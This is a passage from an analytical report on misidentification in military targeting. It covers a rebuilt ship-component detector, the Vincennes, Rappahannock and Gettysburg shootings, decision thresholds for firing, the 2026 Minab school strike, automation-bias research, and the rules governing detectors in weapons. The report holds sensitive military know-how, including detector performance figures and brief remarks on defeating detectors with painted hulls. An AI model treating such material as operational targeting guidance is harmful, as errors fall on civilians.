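| Computer-generated, from nearly overhead | 0.34 | 92% | 18% |

The first score is probably a little too high, because the team reported the best result reached during training. Even so, the drop on unfamiliar images is large, though some of it could be due to the difference between photographs and computer graphics.

A detector with a recall of 26% for components could find more than 26% of destroyers, because each ship has several components it might detect. If three are in view and its misses are independent, it will find at least one about 59% of the time. The misses are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could well be lower, but several images of the same ship would give the detector more chances.

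The 87% precision is little guide to errors on harmless ships because every image showed a warship, as in Westlake's test. The panels also don't indicate whose side a ship is on, because several navies use Aegis.

### What a rebuilt detector can reveal

The rebuilt detector shows roughly what anyone could achieve with 608 public pictures and free software. It also shows which parts of a ship the makers wanted to find, and that the pictures prepared it poorly for overhead views. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a military would be unlikely to use a detector this weak.

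The Berkeley team chose YOLOv8 as a reasonable stand-in for Chinese military software because they thought no state was likely to have better models than the public ones. That assumption is hard to check. Even if it was right, China's navy could have trained the same model on its own drone and satellite images. The team expected that a small number of real images could turn the weak model into a powerful one, but did not test this.

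The rebuilt detector therefore can't show what recall a Chinese system achieves, what threshold it uses or whether it exists. The US Navy would be wrong to take comfort from the 26%. Painting a destroyer with a pattern that defeats the rebuilt detector would also be risky, because a real system might use a different design and the pattern might do little against it.

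## Ships that fired on the wrong target: Vincennes, Rappahannock and Gettysburg

In the three engagements below, crews fired on the wrong target without a decoy or computed pattern misleading them. Two cruisers relied on radar, transponder replies and what sailors told one another, and the guards on a refuelling ship were watching a boat approach, so none of these was a computer-vision failure. But a detector's label would feed into the same kind of decision. The US military investigated each case, so there is an official record of how a wrong identification led to a shot.

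### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

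| | What the crew reported | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | only a code in the mode that airliners use |
| Altitude around launch | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Route | off the flight path, moving to attack | inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 miles from its centre |

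The F-14 label came from the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which sends a radio query and reads the code that an aircraft's transponder returns. A sailor selected the Airbus on a screen as it left the airport. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the equipment accepted replies did not. The sailor had to move that area by hand, and left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the query. The sailor reported a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and someone else labelled the symbol "F-14" on the large display.

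The sailor who called out the aircraft's altitude then reported that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress rejects information that contradicts what they expect. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that listeners had mistaken the falling range figures for altitude. The aircraft did descend through 7,800 feet, but this was 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

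Three other sailors supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. Their agreement may have been no better evidence than one person's report, like the agreement of two sensors that share a fault. The report was also harder to check because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. One of them showed the airway as a single line, so an aircraft well inside it could seem to have strayed.

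One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors recalled identifying a passenger flight, and the frigate's captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft, and he was concentrating on the gunboats for much of that time.

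Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He still judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what the crew told him, and recommended no discipline. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the matter. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, software that merely withheld the wrong label would not have saved the airliner, because the crew needed positive evidence that it was civilian.

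Crowe's first public account contained similar errors. He said the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Official statements made soon after a shooting are therefore weak evidence of what the sensors showed.

### A fishing boat near Jebel Ali

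On 16 July 2012 a 15-metre fishing boat approached the refuelling ship USNS Rappahannock about ten miles off Jebel Ali, a port in Dubai. The Navy said the boat was travelling at more than 28 knots, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting*. The ship's security team fired on it with a heavy machine gun, killing one Indian fisherman and injuring three others.

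The encounter took less than two minutes, according to The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai*. At 28 knots a boat covers about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes. The Navy's investigators found that the boat was moving fast, seemed to be on a collision course and did not respond to a warning laser or warning shots. They concluded that the guards had reason to see the boat as an imminent threat and used appropriate force. Dubai's police chief called the shooting a "clear misjudgment".

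The first official statement, U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (2012), said that the ship's crew had repeatedly tried to warn the boat, but India's ambassador said that a surviving fisherman had told officials there was no warning, according to Newsday's *Fisherman*. Both sides may have been sincere, since people on a fast boat may not notice a laser in afternoon sunlight or hear shots over the engine.

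The guards misjudged the crew's intentions, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they also misidentified the type of boat. Software that correctly labelled it a fishing boat might not have changed their minds. Suicide bombers had killed 17 sailors on USS Cole in 2000, and an exploding dhow, a traditional wooden boat, had killed three from USS Firebolt in 2004. The guards had to infer intent from the boat's speed, course and silence, but a harmless crew in a hurry could behave the same way.

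### A returning jet over the Red Sea

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had a far more modern Aegis system and better networked sensors than Vincennes, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members of the jet ejected and survived. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second jet, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

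Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. They had good reason to expect one, because the Houthis had attacked US warships 170 times in 15 months, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025), and that night had responded to US air strikes sooner than expected.

The cruiser should have been able to recognise a friendly jet by its IFF reply and through Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Both had been unreliable for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. According to The Washington Times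 (2025), a new watch took over while the jets were returning and did not know about the IFF fault. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

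The investigators called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". They also blamed the equipment, poorly prepared watchstanders and a lack of practice, since the cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup", broadly meaning that sailors did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The IFF software problem also affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

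The two inquiries judged the cruisers' captains by different standards. Fogarty asked whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what the crew told him. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him. The second standard is better for a ship with a detector, because otherwise a crew could excuse any shot by saying they had believed the detector's label.

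These errors have continued. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports a preliminary finding that a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the strait on 4 December 2026. The Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* quotes a US official who told CNN that near misses of this kind had been common in the strait, because defending ships means flying close to drones and missiles, where "it's hard to tell what's what".

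### What silence is worth as evidence

The crews of all three ships faced a craft that did not answer. As with ships missing from AIS, silence is weaker evidence of a threat when harmless craft are often silent too. The Airbus pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. Fogarty also found that the Navy's challenges did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

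When an IFF system is faulty, a contact's failure to reply is much weaker evidence that it is a missile. Suppose, for illustration, that an approaching contact is ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile, and that missiles never reply. If 2% of friendly jets fail to reply, silence raises the probability of a missile from 9% to 83%. If half of them fail to reply, silence raises it to only 17%. Gettysburg's operators believed their system was working, but it may have been closer to the second case. A display that shows "no reply" should also show whether the equipment has recently received replies from aircraft known to be friendly.

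### When to fire

How sure a crew should be before firing depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, C_wrong the cost of shooting a harmless one, and C_miss the cost of leaving a hostile one alone. If correct choices cost nothing, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is the better choice only when

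p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

Someone planning a deliberate strike can often look again the next day, so missing a target may do comparatively little harm. If a wrong shot is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold for firing is 20/21, or about 95%. A ship under attack may not get another chance. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

The planner and the ship could use the same detector, but they should act on different scores. In this example, the invented detector with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 now separates hostile boats from harmless ones. The table shows how many of its reports would be correct in each range of scores.

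| Score | Correct if 1,000 of 10,000 boats are hostile | Correct if 20 of 10,000 are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 97% | 41% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 55% | 2% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 11% | 0.2% |

With 1,000 hostile boats, the planner should act only on scores above 0.8, while the ship under attack could act on anything above 0.3. With only 20, no report is reliable enough for the planner, and the ship should not fire on scores below 0.8. Accuracy needs to be checked within each range of scores, because reports in one range can be much less reliable than the average. With 1,000 hostile boats, 83% of all reports above 0.5 are correct, but only 55% of those between 0.5 and 0.8 are.

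In the formula, p is the probability that the target is about to attack, which is easy to confuse with the probability that it is military. In the month before Vincennes shot down the Airbus, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. A crew could conclude that an aircraft it challenged was probably military. But the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February, so none of those 125 challenges had preceded a confirmed attack.

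### What a mistake costs

A 9% threshold for firing is hard to accept when people may die. A ship that fired on every target with a 9% chance of being an attacker would shoot about ten harmless ones for each attacker.

If only deaths are counted, the threshold for firing is much higher for a possible airliner than for a possible fishing boat. Suppose that failing to fire on a real attacker would kill 17 people, as the attack on USS Cole did. If a wrong shot could kill four fishermen, the threshold is 4/21, or 19%. If it could kill 290 passengers, the threshold is 290/307, or 94%. An air attack might kill more than 17 sailors, but the expected toll would have to reach 290 before the threshold fell to 50%. Rogers therefore needed much stronger evidence than the Rappahannock's guards did, unless he could rule out an airliner.

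Rules of engagement can lower the threshold for firing without giving a number. After the mistaken attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasizing that they did not have to wait until someone shot at them. In effect, the revised rules gave more weight to the harm from missing a real threat.

Escalation belongs on both sides of the formula, because a wrong shot and an unanswered attack can each widen a conflict. Even a shooting that starts no war can damage relations. India was dissatisfied with the heavily redacted report on the Rappahannock, according to The Hindu. The Navy paid the dead man's family 500,000 rupees, or about $9,200, and the injured men about $900 each, but these sums are a poor measure of the harm the mistake caused. The three survivors later sued the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *Injured Indian Fishermen File Suit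 Over USNS Rappahannock Shooting* (2014).

Even a correct shot uses a missile that the ship may need later. If this adds a loss m to every shot, the threshold becomes (C_wrong + m) / (C_wrong + C_miss). With C_wrong at 1, C_miss at 10 and m at 0.5, the threshold rises from 9% to 14%.

False alarms can be dangerous even when nobody fires. In June 1988 USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight, which turned as directed and had a near miss with another airliner.

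Frequent false alarms also cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding. Lowering the invented detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises its recall from 90% to 95% but more than triples its false alarms. If the extra false alarms lead the crew to dismiss just 6% of the genuine ones, the crew will act on fewer attackers than before. People can also get used to equipment faults. The strike group left Gettysburg's repeated IFF failures largely unaddressed, perhaps partly for this reason, although poor reporting up the chain of command also contributed.

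### Putting lives and missiles on one scale

Some people will object that a fisherman's life, a diplomatic crisis and a missile cannot be measured in the same unit. The objection is strongest for civilian deaths, because killing an innocent person may be wrong in a way that failing to stop an attacker is not, and no number of saved missiles could make up for it.

The usual reply is that crews weigh wrong strikes against missed targets anyway. A crew that fires when the chance of a real attacker is 9% accepts ten wrong shots for each attacker, whether or not anyone has written the ratio down, and writing it down lets people dispute it before a crisis. The ratio can be approximate. If a wrong strike is anywhere from 5 to 50 times as bad as a missed target, the probability required before firing is between 83% and 98%, and a report with a 41% chance of being correct is below that whole range.

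This reply justifies stating the ratio, but it does not show that every ratio is acceptable. A navy could forbid firing on a possible civilian unless the probability that the target is hostile exceeds a set minimum, and use the formula only above that minimum.

The formula also cannot correct a mistaken estimate of p. The officers advising Rogers were convinced that the aircraft was an attacking F-14, so they would probably have recommended firing even if the threshold had been 95%. A higher threshold could have saved Flight 655 only if someone had also checked the altitude on the console.

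## The Minab school strike and the human check on targets

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on a school day. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once belonged to the base. Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, who had less than four minutes to identify his target, US targeting staff had about nine years to notice that the building on their list was no longer part of the base.

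### The strike and the death toll

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. It found that the first missile hit the school's lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or a blast from next door.

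Nobody has produced a final death toll. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet whose reporters spoke with teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Amnesty International gives the same total and number of children, and the UN mission also reports at least 156 dead. These counts may share sources. Iranian state media gave higher figures. Aydogan's *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026) reports them as 168 children and 14 teachers, while Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports them as 168 people in all. The US government has not confirmed any number.

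### How the record stayed wrong

The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when it was still part of the base, according to Just Security. Several later events could have led to the label being corrected. The table draws on the September account in the Los Angeles Times, Aydogan, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), and Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

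| Date | Chance to correct the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2017 | satellite images showed a new wall or fence and a separate entrance | the target record kept its old label |
| 2018 | an image showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | the same |
| 2019 | an analyst noted changes at the site | the note went into a tool with no link to the target database |
| after 2019 | staff reviewed the building several more times | nobody updated the database |
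| early 2026 | alerts marked target records as out of date | commanders set the alerts aside to save time |

The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Updates take a long time even when ordered. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand targets there. Before the attack on Iran, they updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, and fixed sites such as the one in Minab had to wait. That order makes sense for finding launchers, which move, but it left fixed targets with the oldest information, even though a building's use can change.

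The New York Times reported that targeting staff were using images seven years old. If so, the images dated from about 2019, after the wall was built and the play markings appeared. Someone who examined them without assuming that the label was right could therefore have caught the error, even without newer photographs.

A small rate of change is enough to cause errors on a long list. If a share r of sites turns civilian each year, the share of labels that are wrong after t years is

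1 − (1 − r)^t

If one site label in 1,000 became wrong each year, an invented rate, about 1% of labels would be wrong after ten years. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A list of that length based on ten-year-old records would contain about ten wrong labels. If staff checked every record once a year, it would contain about one.

### What the investigations have found

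By 11 March a military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported. The investigating general submitted the full report in April. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an error, so a complete official account of how the record came to be wrong may still not exist. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report.

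The UN mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The report isn't legally binding, and the US State Department gives it no credibility. Outsiders know of the Pentagon's findings only from officials who spoke anonymously.

### Old records, skipped review or AI

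There is very strong evidence that the error began with an old record. Anonymous officials, the preliminary inquiry and dated satellite images all support this explanation, and no published account contradicts it.

There is also good evidence that reviews were skipped. Three people told CNN that commanders disregarded the alerts, and two of them said this contributed directly to the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Officials who described the investigation could not say whether such a review would have raised doubts. Commanders can also order formal vetting of the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this vetting before the opening day of a war, but according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick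 thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether Central Command ordered it.

Haste can't be the whole explanation. Staff reviewed the building several times in the years after 2019, when no war was about to start, and never changed its label. More time in February would have helped only if the reviewers had checked something other than the record.

The case that AI caused the Minab school strike is weaker than early commentary assumed. No public evidence shows that a vision model picked out the school. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so it predates Project Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. It adds that AI would probably not have made this error, since a web search turned up the school. Reuters'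 *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents how easy the school was to find. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that the attack was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates, although he had no inside knowledge.

The officials who spoke in September described a larger role for software than Albergotti had in March. They said the Minab site was entered into the Maven Smart System with its old label, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take staff hours took several minutes. Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

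"Humans, not AI" is therefore right about where the error began but too simple about why it went uncorrected. People who believe that the software checks for old data have a reason not to check themselves, so the software can contribute to a mistake without producing a wrong output. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said it had already found some anomalies, but nobody has published how many bad records it misses. A similar check might have been possible before the war.

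### How change detection could have helped

Change detection compares two images of the same place. The software lines them up, corrects for differences in brightness, and marks the pixels that differ by more than noise would explain. A wall is thin, but it is long. If n pixels along a line each differ by an average of d, and the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of σ, the line as a whole stands out by

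z = d√n / σ

A 60-metre wall covers about 120 pixels in an image with 50-centimetre pixels. Even if each pixel changes by only one standard deviation, too little to notice by itself, the whole line stands out by about 11 standard deviations. This assumes that the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent. Shadows and poor alignment break that assumption and create false lines.

The choice of the older image matters more than the formula. Comparing images from 2013 and 2026 would have shown the wall, the entrance and the playground, but comparing images from 2019 and 2026 might have shown no change, because the school was already there in both. The older image should be the one used to assign the label, or one from the same date.

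According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can send a suspicious one for computer comparison. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect anything and request the comparison. Software could instead compare every target first and send reviewers the ones that had changed.

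That would produce many false alarms, since military sites often change for military reasons. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian, and the software flags 9 of them along with 20% of the other 990. Reviewers would then have 207 sites to check, of which about 4% have actually become civilian. At 15 minutes per site, the review would take about 52 hours, or one day's work for seven analysts. Even with so many false alarms, the check would take little work compared with planning a war.

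The analyst would still not know from a flag what the building had become. A new wall inside a base could enclose an ammunition store, and barracks have football pitches too. A building detector would help even less, because a school and a headquarters can have the same roof. The detection itself would have been correct, as with a fishing boat reported as hostile. Children in the yard would be a strong clue, but an image taken at night or at the weekend would not show them. The school's website was better evidence of its use than any image of its roof. Some targeting experts now want an automatic check of targets against public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon announced an AI project of this kind in June.

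### Many reviewers, one record

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews normally all review a US target. If each of these six groups independently caught half of the wrong targets, only 1 in 64 would get through. But if the last five groups trust the label that the first one approved, half get through, the same as with a single group. At Minab, the later reviewers appear to have depended on the same database entry.

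The reviewers also have to find something rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything give up the search sooner. An officer who has approved hundreds of sound targets in a row is in a similar position, and in some Maven work the pace has reached 45 seconds per target.

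### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. Volunteers playing drone operators saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian. One of the pictures then reappeared unmarked, and they had to say which kind it had been. A robot gave its own answer, and they could change theirs before deciding whether to fire.

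The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with the volunteers, they still changed their answers in most cases, and in about two thirds of cases in the second of the two experiments. A person who starts out right 70% of the time and gives way that often to random advice would end up right about 57% of the time. The volunteers were not trained analysts and had seen each picture only briefly, so they had good reason to doubt their memory. A targeting officer with the image still on the screen should do better, provided there is time to look at it.

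Training helps, but perhaps less than hoped. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
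|---|---|---|
| inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the machine's suggestions were correct. It mattered when they were wrong, but even the best group then gave the right grade only 46% of the time, and that figure is uncertain because the group had just five radiologists. A commander who judged reviewers by their results when the machine was right could not tell which ones were more likely to catch its mistakes.

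In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The study compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone, but it is a reason not to assume that a short briefing makes staff more careful.

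### When a person and a machine do better together

A person and a machine together can outperform either alone. In *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*, Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016) compared a network with a pathologist on images of lymph nodes. They measured how likely each was to rank a slide with cancer above one without. The network scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966, and their combined judgements 0.995, which cut the pathologist's error by about 85%. The pathologist had examined the slides without seeing the network's answers, and the two often made different mistakes.

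A much larger test supports machine help in routine work. The Swedish MASAI trial (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious spots and sorted the X-rays by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and reduced reading work by 44%. The share of women wrongly recalled barely changed (1.5% with AI, 1.4% without). The trial shows that AI was useful to radiologists, but it had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't show that radiologists with AI do better than AI alone.

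*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat people alone where people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. This suggests that pairing soldiers with software should work well for recognising tanks, if soldiers are still as far ahead of Maven as they were in the 2024 figures.

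For a fixed target like the one in Minab, a reviewer is most useful when using information that the target record lacks. The reviewer could look at a recent image and public sources and write down what the building is before seeing its label. If the two disagreed, the target would be sent back. Checking 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. According to Straight Arrow News, the Pentagon had about 200 people assigned to preventing and assessing civilian harm before it cut roughly 90% of that mission.

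## What official rules require before a detector is used

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. States generally read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, allowing for military as well as humanitarian needs. Attackers with more time must therefore check more. A captain with four minutes can have someone reread a console, while a targeting staff with months can compare satellite images and search the web.

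The protocol also says that if it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. A similar presumption protects objects that civilians normally use, such as schools and houses. Britain accepted the rule on persons only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The United States never ratified the protocol, but since July 2023 its Law of War Manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

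None of these texts sets a maximum error rate. The law treats a report with a 41% chance of being correct differently depending on how it is used. It is a good reason to send a drone for a closer look, but firing on it when a closer look was possible would be very hard to defend. A single legal limit would also have to suit both a ship's crew under attack and a planner with a week to decide. The drawback is that an engineer can't turn "everything feasible" into a specification, and an officer who doesn't know whether a label is right 40% or 97% of the time can't judge how much doubt it leaves.

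Software that speeds up checks may make the duty stricter. If seven analysts could check a thousand targets for changes in a day, as in the Minab example, a staff with weeks to prepare would struggle to argue that the check wasn't feasible.

### Merchant ships and fishing boats

The protocol's detailed rules apply to attacks from the sea against targets on land. For other operations at sea, it requires "all reasonable precautions", which lawyers tend to read as slightly less demanding. The San Remo Manual (1994), written by a group of lawyers and naval experts, gives the fullest account of the rules for ships. It isn't a treaty, but navies draw on it.

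Under the manual, a merchant ship flying an enemy flag becomes a lawful target only through its actions, such as laying mines, carrying troops, sailing in a convoy with enemy warships or refusing an order to stop. Small coastal fishing boats are exempt from attack while they fish normally, accept inspection and keep out of the way of warships. If it is doubtful whether an exempt vessel is helping the enemy's military effort, the attacker must presume that it is not.

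A detector can pick up very little of this. It may correctly classify a ship as a tanker without any evidence that the ship refused an order to stop, and a fishing boat that reports warship movements looks like any other fishing boat. AIS silence is not on the manual's list. A navy also cannot avoid the question by declaring an area of sea closed, as some people have suggested for a war over Taiwan, because under the manual such zones do not release it from its other duties.

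### Whether a detector counts as part of a weapon

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. Software that finds possible targets and shows them to an operator can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so whether it covers a detector depends on what the detector is connected to.

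The table applies the directive's definitions to systems like those in earlier sections. The categories are inferences from the text, not Pentagon rulings.

| System | Likely category | Must meet the directive's testing rules | Needs senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters software or a ship's camera that only labels possible targets | possibly not a weapon system | no, if it is outside the directive | no |
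| Armed drone that shows possible targets to an operator, who chooses one | semi-autonomous | yes | no |
| Missile that homes in on a particular flotilla chosen by an operator | semi-autonomous | yes | no |
| Drone sent to attack any destroyer of a given class that it finds | autonomous | yes | yes |
| Supervised system defending a crewed ship against a mass missile attack | autonomous | yes | no |

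The first row matters most for Maven, whose detections have led to strikes without the software firing anything. A lawyer could argue that Maven is covered, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon and the related equipment it needs. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions centre on the weapon, while AI in the Iran war was used to advise on steps taken before anyone aimed a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. This would close the gap but could also put much ordinary mapping software under weapons rules.

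The third and fourth rows differ because the directive counts a particular flotilla, but not a type of ship, as a "specific target group". The distinction can be unclear in practice. Just Security gives the example of a tank formation that scatters in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives, and asks whether the swarm may still hunt for the individual tanks. A flotilla could scatter too, and the missile's detector would then have to distinguish its ships from other vessels nearby.

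The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets out how to approve weapons that select targets without an operator. Officials have sometimes made it sound stricter. In June 2026, for example, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

Other rules cover advisory software more clearly. The manual from the Pentagon's test office covers all "AI-enabled and autonomous systems", armed or not. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced a pilot scheme in 2024 to accredit image-analysis models themselves. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, applies to AI across the armed forces and the defence ministry, so it covers a detector that only advises a person.

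### Required tests and exceptions

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of the weapons it covers, both during development and under operational conditions. The tests must give confidence that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which for a ship detector should mean painted hulls and decoys. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. After the first operational tests, any change to the weapon must be checked to ensure it has not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its operating environment that call for new tests, such as a move from the Baltic to the South China Sea.

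The directive sets no minimum recall, maximum false-positive rate or other threshold for risk and reliability. It requires a senior technology official to oversee work on minimum thresholds. Its definition of failure refers to keeping risk at "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean removing risk by never attacking. That qualification is sensible, because a weapon could avoid all false positives by never firing, but the definition leaves each programme to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

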